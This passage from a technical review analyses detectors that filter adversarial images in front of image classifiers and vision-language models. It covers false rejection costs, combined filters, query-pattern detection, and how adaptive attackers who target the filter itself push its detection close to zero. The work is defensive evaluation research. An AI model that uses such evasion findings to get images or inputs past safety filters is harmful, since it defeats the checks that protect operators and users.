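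The break-even share also depends on how often the attack works on an unprotected classifier. Across the ten attacks that Meng tried on CIFAR-10, the share ranges from 3.9% to 6.6% if all errors count equally. It is highest for a form of FGSM where the unprotected classifier still labelled 46% of the attacked images correctly. On MNIST, MagNet lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 99.4% to 99.1%. The break-even share is 0.3% for the Carlini and Wagner attack but 8.6% for the weakest FGSM attack, because the unprotected classifier already labelled 96.8% of those images correctly. The MNIST figures are rough because the 0.3-point drop is only three of the 1,000 test images.

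All of these gains were measured against attackers who knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters. When Meng removed the detectors and let the attack target the same reformer that MagNet used, accuracy fell to about 0%. If an attacker could also get past the detectors, the filter would only reduce accuracy on clean images, and it would not be worth using whatever share of the images were adversarial.

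### What AEGIS's accuracy gain measures

Boughdiri and colleagues report that AEGIS's discriminator, SemantiGAN, raises "classifier accuracy" from 86.2% to 90.7%. This increase almost certainly doesn't measure what an operator wants to know, which is whether the classifier labels more images correctly because a filter removes the attacks.

The same two figures appear in the ablation study, which removes one part of AEGIS at a time and measures what changes. The full system's accuracy is 90.7%, and its accuracy without SemantiGAN is 86.2%. Boughdiri and colleagues define accuracy as the share of images that AEGIS assigns to the correct one of its six categories, none of which is a type of object. AEGIS could therefore reach 100% accuracy even if the object classifier mislabeled the objects in the images.

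The published algorithm passes every image on without using SemantiGAN's verdict, so the gain doesn't come from rejecting images either. As with the drop in AUROC, it is unclear why removing SemantiGAN would change the accuracy.

The 90.7% figure could also describe how well the discriminator separates clean from adversarial images. At its published rates, SemantiGAN alone would accept 9,620 of the 10,000 clean test images and reject 44,800 of the 50,000 adversarial ones. That is 54,420 correct decisions out of 60,000, also 90.7% (our calculation), though the match may be a coincidence. The baseline is just as unclear, because the ablation study gives an accuracy of 82.3% for a configuration with no defence, and an undefended object classifier would not sort images by type of attack.

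The discriminator's published rates put bounds on its effect as a real filter. With a false rejection rate of 3.8%, it would lower an object classifier's clean accuracy by at most 3.8 points. With a recall of 89.6%, it would bring adversarial accuracy to at least 89.6% on attacks like those in the test set. If those attacks always fooled the classifier, the filter would raise overall accuracy whenever they made up more than about 4.1% of incoming images, and perhaps at lower shares. To find the actual effect, Boughdiri and colleagues would need to measure accuracy over Tiny ImageNet's 200 object classes, with and without rejection, separately for clean and adversarial images.

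### Rejecting attacks or rejecting errors

So far, the ideal filter has been one that rejects every adversarial image and accepts every clean one. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that a filter should instead reject images that the classifier will mislabel, whether or not anyone has altered them.

If the classifier has no protection of its own, rejecting adversarial images is nearly the same as rejecting images it would mislabel. Pang and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD, and it labelled only 0.2% of the altered images correctly. But an adversarially trained classifier of the same design labelled 53.6% correctly, so a filter that rejected every attack on it would discard a correct label more than half the time.

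The table compares two imaginary perfect filters in front of the adversarially trained classifier, which labels 82.7% of clean images correctly (our calculations).

| | Filter that rejects every attack | Filter that rejects every error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images rejected | 0% | 17.3% |
| Clean images accepted but mislabelled | 17.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial images rejected | 100% | 46.4% |
| Adversarial images given the right label | 0% | 53.6% |
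| Joint clean accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Joint adversarial accuracy | 100% | 100% |

Joint accuracy can't distinguish between these filters because it counts a rejected clean image and a mislabelled one as equal failures, and a rejected attack and a correctly labelled one as equal successes. The error filter never rejects an image that the classifier would have labelled correctly, yet it scores badly on the usual measures of a filter. Its recall is 46.4%, its false rejection rate is 17.3%, and its precision would be 2.6% if 1% of images were adversarial.

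Which filter is better depends on what the operator does with its output. The error filter suits an operator who needs as many correct labels as possible and prefers no label to a wrong one. The attack filter is better for detecting tampering, because someone whose attack fails may try again. An attack filter can also work without access to the classifier, as SemantiGAN does, while an error filter has to predict what a particular classifier will get wrong.

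Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, give a reason not to reject every attack. A self-driving car can be dangerous at high speed if its classifier stops returning labels, because the driver may not take over in time. They want a system to label weakly altered images when it can and reject only those it would probably mislabel. They add that an attacker may want the system to reject images. A perfect attack filter would give that attacker complete control over when this happens, yet under Meng's rule each of those rejections counts as a success.

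Errors are hard to predict under attack. The obvious score is the classifier's confidence in its chosen label, but attackers can raise it. Pang and colleagues tested this score with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly labelled images. The adversarially trained classifier's accuracy was 57.2% on the PGD images it accepted, compared with 53.6% without rejection. Accuracy rose to 88.8% when they instead used the "true confidence", the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. No working filter can compute this score, because that requires the correct label, but the result shows how much a better score might gain.

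The proposed solution is a small helper network that estimates the true confidence. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the filter multiplies by the ordinary confidence. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.80 for "cat" and 0.16 for "dog". The helper should output 0.20, which lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.16, the probability of the correct label. When the classifier chooses the right label, the helper should output 1 and leave the confidence unchanged.

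Pang and colleagues prove that the helper need not be exact. If its output is within 0.25 of the ideal value and the filter first rejects every image with an ordinary confidence of two thirds or less, then among the remaining images the product is above one half for every correctly labelled image and below one half for every mislabelled one. With a less accurate helper, the confidence limit must be higher, so the filter rejects more images at the first step. The proof covers only images on which the helper is accurate enough, and an attacker can search for images on which it is not.

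A system can also try to repair the images it flags. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) combines a detector with a method that attacks a flagged image again to change its label back to the right one. A flagged adversarial image then counts as a success only if the repair works. When the detector flags a clean image by mistake, repair may be worse than rejection, because the second attack can turn a correct label into a wrong one. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy on clean images was about 86% to 87%, so this could happen to roughly one clean image in seven.

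### Caps on rejecting correctly labelled images

If rejecting a mislabelled clean image does no harm, there is little reason to limit the overall false rejection rate. Several papers instead limit only the rejection of clean images that the classifier labels correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, allow their filter to reject at most 1% of those images. Pang and colleagues allow 5%. Addepalli and colleagues allow 10%, but as a share of all clean images.

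Such a cap sets a minimum for joint clean accuracy. For a classifier that labels 90% of clean images correctly, joint clean accuracy is at least 89.1% under Stutz and colleagues' rule, 85.5% under a 5% cap and 80% under Addepalli and colleagues' rule. But the cap does little to limit the total number of clean images the filter rejects, because rejected images that the classifier would have mislabelled do not count towards it.

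The results of Addepalli and colleagues show how large this gap can be. Their classifier makes 100 predictions for each image, adding random noise to its internal values each time, and returns the most common label. If too few of the predictions agree, it rejects the image. On CIFAR-10, it labelled 77.7% of clean images correctly without rejection. With rejection, it labelled 89.6% of the accepted clean images correctly. If the filter used its full allowance of 10%, the system accepted and correctly labelled 67.7% of clean images. Since these would be 89.6% of the accepted clean images, we calculate that the filter would have accepted about 75.5% of all clean images and rejected 24.5%.

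On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the same calculation gives a false rejection rate of about 50%. Accuracy on accepted clean images rose from 47.5% to 74.4%, but only about 37.5% of clean images were both accepted and labelled correctly. A reader who saw only the 10% cap and the higher accuracy could easily miss that the system rejected about half of the clean images.

Measuring accuracy only on accepted images can also reverse the ranking of two systems under attack. Stutz and colleagues train a classifier to be unsure about adversarial images, so that a filter can reject images with low confidence. Addepalli and colleagues compared this system with their own on CIFAR-10 under six attacks, applying the 10% cap to both.

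| | Stutz and colleagues | Addepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and labelled correctly under all six attacks | 0% | 43.2% |
| Accepted and mislabelled under at least one attack | 8.5% | 33.7% |
| Reported accuracy on accepted images | 0% | 56.2% |
| Neither attack nor classifier error gets through (joint adversarial accuracy, our calculation) | 91.5% | 66.3% |

The reported accuracy divides the first row by the sum of the first two. The system of Stutz and colleagues fails completely by this measure, because every image can be altered so that the filter rejects it or the classifier mislabels it. The system does clearly better by Meng's rule, because few altered images get through with a wrong label. An operator who can safely do without a label would prefer this system, but the driver of a fast car might not.

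The 91.5% figure is probably too high. Addepalli and colleagues report that an attack adapted to Stutz and colleagues' system got 36.5% of adversarial images accepted with changes of at most 3/255 per pixel value. The main comparison allowed changes of up to 8/255. Smaller changes left the classifier more confident, so the filter accepted more of the altered images.

Yun and colleagues report joint adversarial accuracy at fixed false rejection rates, which makes the trade-off between the two easier to see. They let the attacker target both their filter and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. With 5% of clean images rejected, joint adversarial accuracy was 21% to 23%. When they put the same filter in front of an adversarially trained classifier, joint adversarial accuracy was about 93%. Both figures cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so accuracy over all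 images would probably be lower.

In another test, which used a different attack on the ordinary classifier, raising the false rejection rate from 5% to 50% increased joint adversarial accuracy from 33.7% to 80.8%. This is a gain of 47 points, but the filter also rejects another 45% of clean images. If the classifier would have labelled nearly all of those correctly, and all errors count equally, the change would raise overall accuracy only if attacks made up nearly half of the incoming images.

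## Which clean images are rejected and what happens to them

A false rejection rate is an average over all clean images, and filters reject some clean images far more often than others. The harm from a false rejection depends on what the operator does with the image afterwards.

### Ambiguous images

A filter may wrongly reject a clean image when the classifier is unsure about it. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) built a filter, described in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, that simplifies images much as feature squeezing does. It has no score threshold and rejects an image if simplifying it changes the classifier's label. In their tests, it caught 95.0% of 21,673 adversarial images and wrongly rejected 2.1% of an equal number of clean ones, a precision of 97.8%.

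Liang and colleagues traced some of the false alarms to pictures that are hard to label. One photograph of mixed fruit has the correct label "pineapple", which GoogLeNet gave only 19.6% confidence, compared with 10.9% for "lemon". After the filter simplified the picture, GoogLeNet's top label changed to "lemon", so the filter rejected it. They attribute the error to the image rather than the filter or the classifier, and suggest comparing the top five labels for such pictures.

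Their published counts support the explanation beyond this one example. The weakest FGSM attack they tried on handwritten digits fooled the classifier on 450, and the filter wrongly rejected 24 of the clean originals (5.3%). The strongest fooled it on 4,351, and the filter rejected 32 of the originals (0.7%). If the 24 are among the 32, the filter rejected only 8 of the other 3,900 or so, and false rejections were about 26 times as common among the first 450. Those 450 probably lie close to a boundary between labels, since a faint attack was enough to change how they were classified. These are our calculations, and they assume that the clean images in each test were the originals of the altered ones.

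The filter also rejected a larger share of clean photographs (6.9%) than of clean digits (1.0%), and the overall rate is only 2.1% because four-fifths of the clean images were digits (our calculations). Photographs tolerate less simplification. In an early experiment, reducing each colour channel to two shades worked best for digits, but its precision on photographs was only 57.5%. If half of those photographs were clean, the filter rejected about 70% of the clean ones with two shades and about 8% with six. The final version therefore measures how varied the pixel values are and simplifies plain images more than detailed ones.

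An unusual clean image may be rejected even at a higher threshold. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022) includes a case study of a clean image that a detector called AdvJudge scored close to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. The classifier's responses to shifted and flipped copies of the image contributed most to the high score. An operator would have to raise the threshold so far to accept this image that many attacks would probably pass too.

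### Noise, blur and compression

Real-world photographs are often blurred, grainy or heavily compressed, and a filter may mistake this ordinary damage for an attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on adversarial images and on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same problem. They recommend that researchers also test defences on corrupted photographs, such as those in the ImageNet-C collection.

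Some tests on damaged images leave out the hardest cases. *Feature-Filter* (2021) reports a detector that accepted close to 95% of clean photographs with Poisson noise, the kind of grain that appears in low light, and did about as well with two other kinds of noise. But the test counted only images that the classifier labeled the same with and without the noise. It left out clean photographs whose label changes under a little noise, which a filter is likely to reject.

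*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims that its detector does not mistake natural corruption for an attack. The supporting table covers only Gaussian noise, on which the detector had 96.4% accuracy and 99% AUROC. If half of the test images were clean, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of them (our calculation). That is a good result for noise, but the collection the paper used also contains blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, which change an image in other ways.

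Compression can have a much larger effect. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, worked with deepfake detectors and estimated the JPEG quality of each image, with 100 as the best score. The false positive rate on real images was 87.2% when the quality was below 50 and 6.7% when it was 90 or above. These rates may not apply to a filter in front of an ordinary classifier, but they show how misleading an average over well-preserved images can be.

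Kim and colleagues also tried to catch adversarial images by smoothing each picture slightly and measuring how much a deepfake detector's output changed. With the best of six detectors, AUROC ranged from 81% to 98% across four sources of adversarial images, but the signal collapsed at a JPEG quality of about 70. Resaving a clean image as a JPEG made it look like an attack, much more than adding noise or blur did. Photographs are often compressed several times as they pass between phones, websites and messaging services, so an operator should measure false rejections on images that have been shared in the same way.

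### Unequal rejection between groups

A filter may reject some people's images more often if those images are darker, blurrier or less like the training data. The closest evidence comes from selective classification, where a classifier withholds its label when its confidence is low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found that this usually raises average accuracy on the images that still get a label, but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. An operator who looks only at the average would miss the wider gap.

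The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that this gap widens when the classifier relies on spurious correlations, such as a background that often appears with an object but doesn't define it. Accuracy before any labels are withheld is a strong indicator of how large the gap will become. Jones and colleagues found that withholding labels can work well if the groups start with equal accuracy, so reducing the gap depends mostly on how the classifier is trained.

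These findings are about the classifier's accuracy on the images it accepts, not the share of each group's images that are rejected. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal rejection rates to future work. The more recent figures in this section compare kinds of image, such as sharp and compressed photographs, rather than groups of people.

A filter's overall false rejection rate can hide large differences between groups of users. In an invented example, 10% of users have old phones, and a filter rejects 20% of their clean images but only 2% of everyone else's. We calculate that the overall false rejection rate would be 3.8%, the same as AEGIS's, but users with old phones would receive more than half of the rejections. If they each sent ten images, they would have an 89% chance of at least one rejection, compared with 18% for other users. An operator can detect this difference only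 by measuring the rate separately for each group or device.

### Responses to a rejected image

If a service receives one million images a day and nearly all of them are clean, a filter with a false rejection rate of 3.8% will reject about 38,000 clean images a day.

The easiest option for the operator is to discard rejected images, but the senders then get no label, and they can't correct the problem if nobody tells them why their images were rejected. The operator also has no record of which clean images the filter wrongly rejects, unless the system keeps a sample.

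Human review takes far longer. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per image, 38,000 images take about 317 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 40 people. At 10 seconds per image, they would take about 106 hours, and at two minutes, about 1,267. If attacks are rare, reviewers spend nearly all of that time on clean images.

Reviewers can supply the right label, but they often can't tell whether anyone has tampered with the image, because they can't see faint noise. Review therefore works best where the operator mainly needs a correct label. An operator investigating attacks would need other evidence, such as the original file or the sender's history.

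The service could instead ask the user for a new image, which makes more work for the user. If each photograph independently had a 3.8% chance of rejection, about 1,440 of the million users would be rejected twice. But the causes of rejection often persist. In the example with old phones, about 4,360 users would be rejected twice, and 92% of them would have old phones (our calculations). Asking again also gives an attacker a second attempt. If each attempt independently had a 10.4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of two would pass is 19.7%, so recall over both attempts would fall from 89.6% to 80.3%.

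A machine such as a car can respond to an alarm by slowing down or stopping, but a false rejection rate that is tolerable for uploaded photographs would be too high here. If the car classifies ten images a second, a rate of 3.8% means a false alarm every 2.6 seconds on average. If the images were independent, requiring five alarms in a row before stopping would reduce this to about one false stop in two weeks of continuous driving. But successive images from a moving car show nearly the same scene, so if the filter wrongly rejects one, it will probably reject the next several too.

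If a service punishes people for sending rejected images, its false rejection rate must be much lower still. Someone who sends 100 clean images to a filter with a false rejection rate of 3.8% has a 98% chance of having at least one rejected, if the rejections are independent. A service that banned accounts after one rejection would soon ban nearly all of its regular users.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, give a rule that takes the cost of the response into account, for a system that can withhold its label. Let an ordinary labelling error cost 1, let labelling an adversarial image cost e, and let withholding a label cost a. The system should label image x only if

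P(clean | x) × P(label wrong if clean) + P(adversarial | x) × e < a

Suppose an image has a 20% chance of being adversarial, the classifier has a 10% chance of mislabelling it if it is clean, and e is 10. The left side is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.08, so a service should give a label only if a missing label is more than 2.08 times as bad as an ordinary error. A service that can easily ask for another photograph has a low a and should withhold the label.

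Li and Li tried the rule on 2,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial photographs, with e set to 10. When the penalty for withholding a label was low, the system withheld labels from every adversarial image and many clean ones. When the penalty was high, it labelled every image. The unlabelled clean images included those the classifier was unsure of, so accuracy on the remaining clean images rose.

### Repairing the image

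A system can also try to undo the attack and classify the image again. Li and Li did this by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. This raised the share of adversarial images with the right label among the classifier's top five from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the unaltered originals.

The filter of Liang and colleagues classifies a simplified version of the image, so it also produces a repaired label. That label was correct for 94% of the adversarial images the filter caught. The share was about 95% for digits and 89% for photographs, but only 75% for the stronger of two FGSM attacks on photographs.

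Repairing with this filter does the most harm to clean images. The filter rejects an image only if its label changes, so returning the new label creates an error for every rejected clean image that was originally labelled correctly. On the photographs, this would happen to 6.9% of clean images, while 81% of adversarial images would be caught and correctly relabelled. If all errors count equally and the classifier would otherwise label every clean image correctly and every adversarial image wrongly, relabelling increases the number of correct labels only when attacks make up more than about 8% of incoming images (our calculations).

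### Combining several filters

The remaining response is a second check. The combined error rates of several filters depend on whether the system rejects an image only when all of them flag it or when any one of them does.

Li and Li's detector requires all of them to agree. It is a cascade, a series of small classifiers that examine successive layers of the image classifier. An image leaves the cascade as soon as one stage judges it clean, and the system rejects it only if every stage flags it. If stage i flags a share fᵢ of the clean images that reach it and a share tᵢ of the adversarial ones, then after K stages

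false rejection rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

recall = t₁ × t₂ × … × t_K

These formulas are exact when each stage's rate covers only the images that reach it. If the rates instead come from testing each filter on all images, multiplying them is correct only if the filters make their mistakes independently.

A cascade can work well even if each stage is poor at recognising clean images. If each of five stages flagged half of the clean images that reached it, only 3.1% would be flagged by all five. But the share of attacks caught also shrinks with each stage, so each stage must catch nearly every attack. Li and Li set each stage to flag 97% of adversarial images for the classifier AlexNet and 98% for VGG. Five stages at 97% would catch 86% of attacks overall, and nine at 98% would catch 83% (our calculations). In early experiments with VGG, the first layer alone cleared more than 80% of clean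 images without clearing any attacks.

The cascade did much worse in a later test. Liang and colleagues, drawing on experiments by Carlini and Wagner, list its false positive rate as 92%. Multiplying the small rates at each stage gives a low false rejection rate only if those rates stay small on new images.

MagNet, by contrast, rejects an image if any one detector flags it. The total false rejection rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the detectors' separate quotas, which is 2.5% for Meng's CIFAR-10 detectors. The total would be 2.48% if the detectors made their mistakes independently, and could be as low as 1% if they flagged the same images. When quotas are this small, the sum is a good estimate of the total for independent filters.

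Correlation matters much more when both filters must agree to reject an image. Suppose two filters each reject 5% of clean images and catch 90% of adversarial ones. If their decisions on clean images have a correlation of ρ, the share of clean images they both flag is f² + ρf(1 − f), where f is 5%. The same formula with f at 90% gives the share of adversarial images they both catch. The table shows the results we calculated.

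| Rule | Rate | No correlation | Correlation of 0.3 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if both flag the image | False rejection rate | 0.25% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Reject if both flag the image | Recall | 81% | 84% | 90% |
| Reject if either flags the image | False rejection rate | 9.75% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Reject if either flags the image | Recall | 99% | 96% | 90% |

If an image is rejected only when both filters flag it, a moderate correlation between the filters makes false rejections almost seven times as common and adds less than three percentage points of recall. If either filter can reject an image alone, correlation lowers both recall and the false rejection rate. Under either rule, the second filter is useless if it flags exactly the same images as the first.

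Different filters are likely to flag some of the same clean images, because an ambiguous or badly compressed photograph can trigger several filters at once. The paired versions of HAWKEYE, for instance, often flagged the same clean photographs. If an image is rejected only when two filters both flag it, the filters should therefore examine different properties, so that they flag the same attacks but different clean images. An operator can check this by running both filters on the same clean images and counting how many they both flag.

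### A cheap check before an expensive one

If most images are clean, a system can save time by clearing the obvious ones quickly and examining only the rest. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses this approach to protect a vision-language model instead of a plain classifier. Such a model answers questions about images or describes them in words.

VALD first makes ten altered copies of the image using slight cropping, pixel masking, blurring and JPEG compression. The model's image encoder turns the original and the copies into lists of numbers. If the copies' lists are similar enough on average to the original's, VALD treats the image as clean and the model answers as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that about 95% of clean images pass.

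For the other images, the model describes the original and the ten copies, and VALD measures how much the eleven descriptions differ in meaning. If the differences are small, VALD returns the original description. Otherwise, a larger language model, which is not given the image, combines the descriptions into one by keeping what most of them have in common.

The model LLaVA takes 1.8 seconds to describe an image without any defence. With VALD, an image that passes the early check takes 1.9 seconds, and one that goes through every step takes 22.9 seconds. VALD averaged 12.8 seconds per image when half of the images were clean and 3.8 seconds when 95% were. SmoothVLM, a rival defence that processes every image in full, takes 52.7 seconds.

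Almost all of the extra time for clean images comes from false alarms. The early check adds 0.1 seconds to each image, while sending 5% of clean images through the remaining steps adds about one second to the average (our calculation). Comparing the descriptions does little to reduce this time because it clears only another 0.5% to 1% of clean images, and only after the model has taken 18 seconds to write the descriptions.

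Across three models, VALD cleared 93% to 96% of clean images and caught 91% to 99.9% of adversarial ones. With LLaVA, the share of flagged images that were adversarial fell from about 96% when half of all images were clean to 57% when 95% were clean. A false alarm mostly causes a delay, but it would be a serious problem if VALD discarded the images it flagged. LLaVA's descriptions of clean images scored 0.722 for similarity to human-written ones without a defence and 0.733 when every clean image went through VALD's full process.

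The full process can still introduce mistakes. For one picture of two parked motorcycles with heavy added noise, the model described three motorcycles in most of the copies, and the combined description also included three.

Kadvil and colleagues note that the more images the early check clears, the greater the risk of missing an attack. In their tests, descriptions of attacked images were almost as good with the early check as when every image went through the full process, which suggests that the missed attacks did little damage. The threshold also needs adjusting for each source of images. When they applied thresholds set on one collection of photographs to another, VALD still caught nearly all attacks but wrongly flagged more clean images. These extra false alarms would make a service slower and more expensive to run, but would not lead to more wrong answers.

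### Removing false alarms from repeated queries

Some filters look for attacks in a series of images instead of a single one. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier often has to send it thousands of nearly identical images, adjusting each one based on the classifier's last answer. A filter called Blacklight flags images that closely resemble earlier ones. It could also flag clean images from a fixed security camera, which sends nearly identical images all day.

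*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector with two phases. The first phase cuts each image into small strips of pixels, rounds their values, and compares a random selection with strips from earlier images. Lee and colleagues deliberately set its threshold low, so it catches nearly every attack but also many harmless series of images.

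Once a series contains at least 15 similar images, the second phase examines the classifier's confidence in the label it gave to the first of them. This confidence tends to drift in an attack, because the attacker bases each image on the classifier's answers to earlier ones, but Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern in a harmless series. They apply the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series depend on earlier values, and flag the series if a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

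On ImageNet photographs, the two-phase filter caught almost every attack image, with an average false positive rate of 6% and a maximum of 9%. Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 42% with its recommended settings, and most of its false alarms came from camera images. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight for accuracy, it raised no false alarms but caught only 54% of attack images. No single similarity threshold could both catch the attacks and avoid false alarms, because harmless camera images resemble each other as much as an attacker's images do.

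The meaning of the 6% is not entirely clear. For this experiment, Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of flagged images that are harmless and the true positive rate as the share that belong to an attack. Those two shares would have to add up to 100%, but the published averages are 6% and 100%. Their earlier definitions, the share of all harmless images that are flagged and the share of all attack images that are flagged, fit the numbers better. Under those definitions, the filter flagged about 420 of the 7,000 harmless images in a typical test.

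The main experiment also shuffled the camera images, which would remove any gradual drift in confidence and make them easier to recognise as harmless. In a further test on 100 series of successive camera images, the two-phase filter flagged none, while Blacklight flagged 96 with its ImageNet settings. Lee and colleagues suggest that a service could respond to an alarm by banning the account or reporting it to the authorities. With no false alarms in 100 series, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3% (our calculation), which would be high for penalties that severe.

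## Attacks the filter has not seen and attackers who know about it

A false rejection rate measured on ordinary clean images should roughly hold in use, because nobody picks clean images to defeat the filter. But recall can be far lower in use than in a test, because attackers can switch to the kind of attack that the filter catches least often, or design images to pass that particular filter.

### Why recall holds only for the attacks tested

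A published recall is an average over the adversarial images in one test. If attack i makes up a share wᵢ of those images and the filter catches a share Rᵢ of them, then

recall = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

A filter's measured recall depends on the mix of attacks researchers put in the test, and attackers can change that mix once the filter is in use. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the images made with one attack and 60% of those made with another. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 79%. Attackers who notice which images get through will send only the second kind, and recall will drop to 60%. The published figure does not cover attacks left out of the test, so it sets no lower limit on recall against them.

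Boughdiri and colleagues report that AEGIS's AUROC falls from 96.1% on FGSM to 88.3% on geometric changes. Recall at a fixed false rejection rate probably falls much more. In the table, we convert each AUROC into recall at a false rejection rate of 3.8%, assuming that clean and adversarial scores follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Attack | In the training set | AUROC of the full system | Recall under the bell-curve assumption |
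|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 96.1% | 76% |
| PGD | Yes | 94.2% | 67% |
| Patch | Yes | 91.0% | 55% |
| Functional | Yes | 89.4% | 50% |
| Geometric | Yes | 88.3% | 46% |
| PGD combined with rotation and scaling | No | 86.5% | 42% |

These recalls are rough, and all of them are lower than the discriminator's published recall of 89.6%. On these assumptions, an attacker who switched from FGSM to geometric changes would raise the share of images that pass the filter from 24% to 54%.

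The last row shows AEGIS's main test on an unfamiliar attack, which combined PGD with random rotation and scaling. Boughdiri and colleagues kept the resulting images out of training, but the test is fairly mild because the discriminator had already trained on PGD images and on geometric changes separately. They also mention AUROCs of about 84% to 86% on three other attacks outside the training set, but attribute these to earlier evaluations and give no details.

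Boughdiri and colleagues argue that AEGIS copes with new attacks partly by becoming less certain. The entropy of its predictions, their measure of uncertainty, was 0.23 on clean images, between 1.12 and 1.45 on the five known attacks, and 1.48 on the new combined attack. High entropy may indicate that an image has been altered, but it hardly distinguishes a new attack from a known one. They put the increase over known attacks at 0.91, which doesn't match these figures.

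Another test of AEGIS used FGSM and PGD images made with two other classifiers, as an attacker without access to AEGIS's own classifier might do. The AUROC was between 88.2% and 91.2%, lower than for FGSM and PGD images made with AEGIS's classifier. One possible reason is that images made with other classifiers disturb AEGIS's classifier less, so the stability test has less to detect. Such images may also fool the classifier less often, so a lower AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that more attacks succeed.

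Boughdiri and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the classifier, but they report no attacks that also target the filter. They list adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, among the remaining risks.

### Filters faced with unfamiliar attacks

How much worse a filter performs on an unfamiliar attack seems to depend on how closely the attack resembles those it trained on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their filter, which compares an image with 70 general phrases, on PGD images alone. On four other attacks, across three image sets and three versions of the image model, its AUROC ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%.

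We compared these results with those of filters trained on the matching attack. The average loss was 1.6 percentage points on AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks including refined forms of PGD. It was 2.8 points on MI-FGSM, another iterative version of FGSM, and 3.7 points on CW. The largest loss, 6.8 points, was on the attack that warps the image, which has the least in common with PGD.

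A filter designed for another purpose can miss nearly all attacks. *VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences for a model that makes decisions about images, such as choosing between options or drawing a box around an object. Two were content-safety filters, designed to flag inappropriate pictures, and on average they caught fewer than 9% of successful attacks. This is unsurprising, because a rotated street scene or a picture with misleading text on it contains nothing inappropriate. But an operator who already runs a content filter might wrongly assume that it also gives some protection against tampering.

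The other four defences process every image before it reaches the model, by compressing, resizing or smoothing it, or by reducing the number of colours. They stopped 18% to 28% of successful attacks. Smoothing stopped the most, but it also turned 14% of the model's correct boxes on unaltered images into wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to any of the defences, so an attacker who knew about them would probably do better.

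### Attackers who know about the filter

An informed attacker knows that the filter exists and looks for an image that both misleads the classifier and passes the filter. Good results against other attackers are weak evidence of how well the filter will work against this one.

A defence published in 2019 was reported to catch 49% of adversarial ImageNet images in the worst case, compared with 0% for earlier methods, but it also rejected 20% of clean images. The 49% reflects only the worst case the testers found, and a better attack could lower it further.

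The filter of Vashagh and Razavi-Far also performs much worse against attackers who know about it. When the attacks targeted the filter as well as the classifier, its average AUROC over three kinds of attack was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten categories. For comparable attacks that ignored the filter, we calculate averages of 99.5% and 98.6%. On CIFAR-10, the chance that the filter rates an adversarial image as less suspicious than a clean one rose from about 1 in 185 to 1 in 5.

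Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as substantial remaining performance, and the filter outperformed four rivals that measure distances between images inside the model. Attacks designed against each rival reduced average AUROCs to between 65% and 75%. But they don't report recall against informed attackers. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, recall at a false rejection rate of 5% would be about 31% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on STL-10 (our calculation).

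### RADAR

If a filter fails against informed attackers, its developers can train it on the images those attackers produce. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) introduces RADAR, which applies adversarial training to the filter and leaves the classifier unchanged.

Lapid and colleagues began with six filters, each a standard neural network retrained to tell clean images from PGD images. On new PGD images, all six had an AUROC of 100%. They then ran two published attack methods that target the filter and the classifier together, with full access to both. The average AUROC fell to about 13% on CIFAR-10 and about 0% on SVHN and ImageNet. An AUROC of 0% means that the filter scored every adversarial image as less suspicious than every clean one. With thresholds that rejected 5% of clean images, between 84% and 99% of the attacks succeeded, on average.

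RADAR trains the filter for 20 more passes through the data. For each batch of clean images, Lapid and colleagues attacked the current version of the filter and added the resulting images to the batch, labelled as adversarial. Afterwards, the average AUROC against the same two attack methods was 98% to 99%, and no more than 2% of attacks succeeded on average. Most of the filters also had an AUROC of at least 99% when protecting classifiers they had not trained with.

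Lapid and colleagues also compared RADAR with four earlier filters. They let attacks change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and set each filter to reject 5% of clean images. RADAR withstood 99.8% of attacks, a filter called ContraNet withstood about 90%, and the other three withstood almost none.

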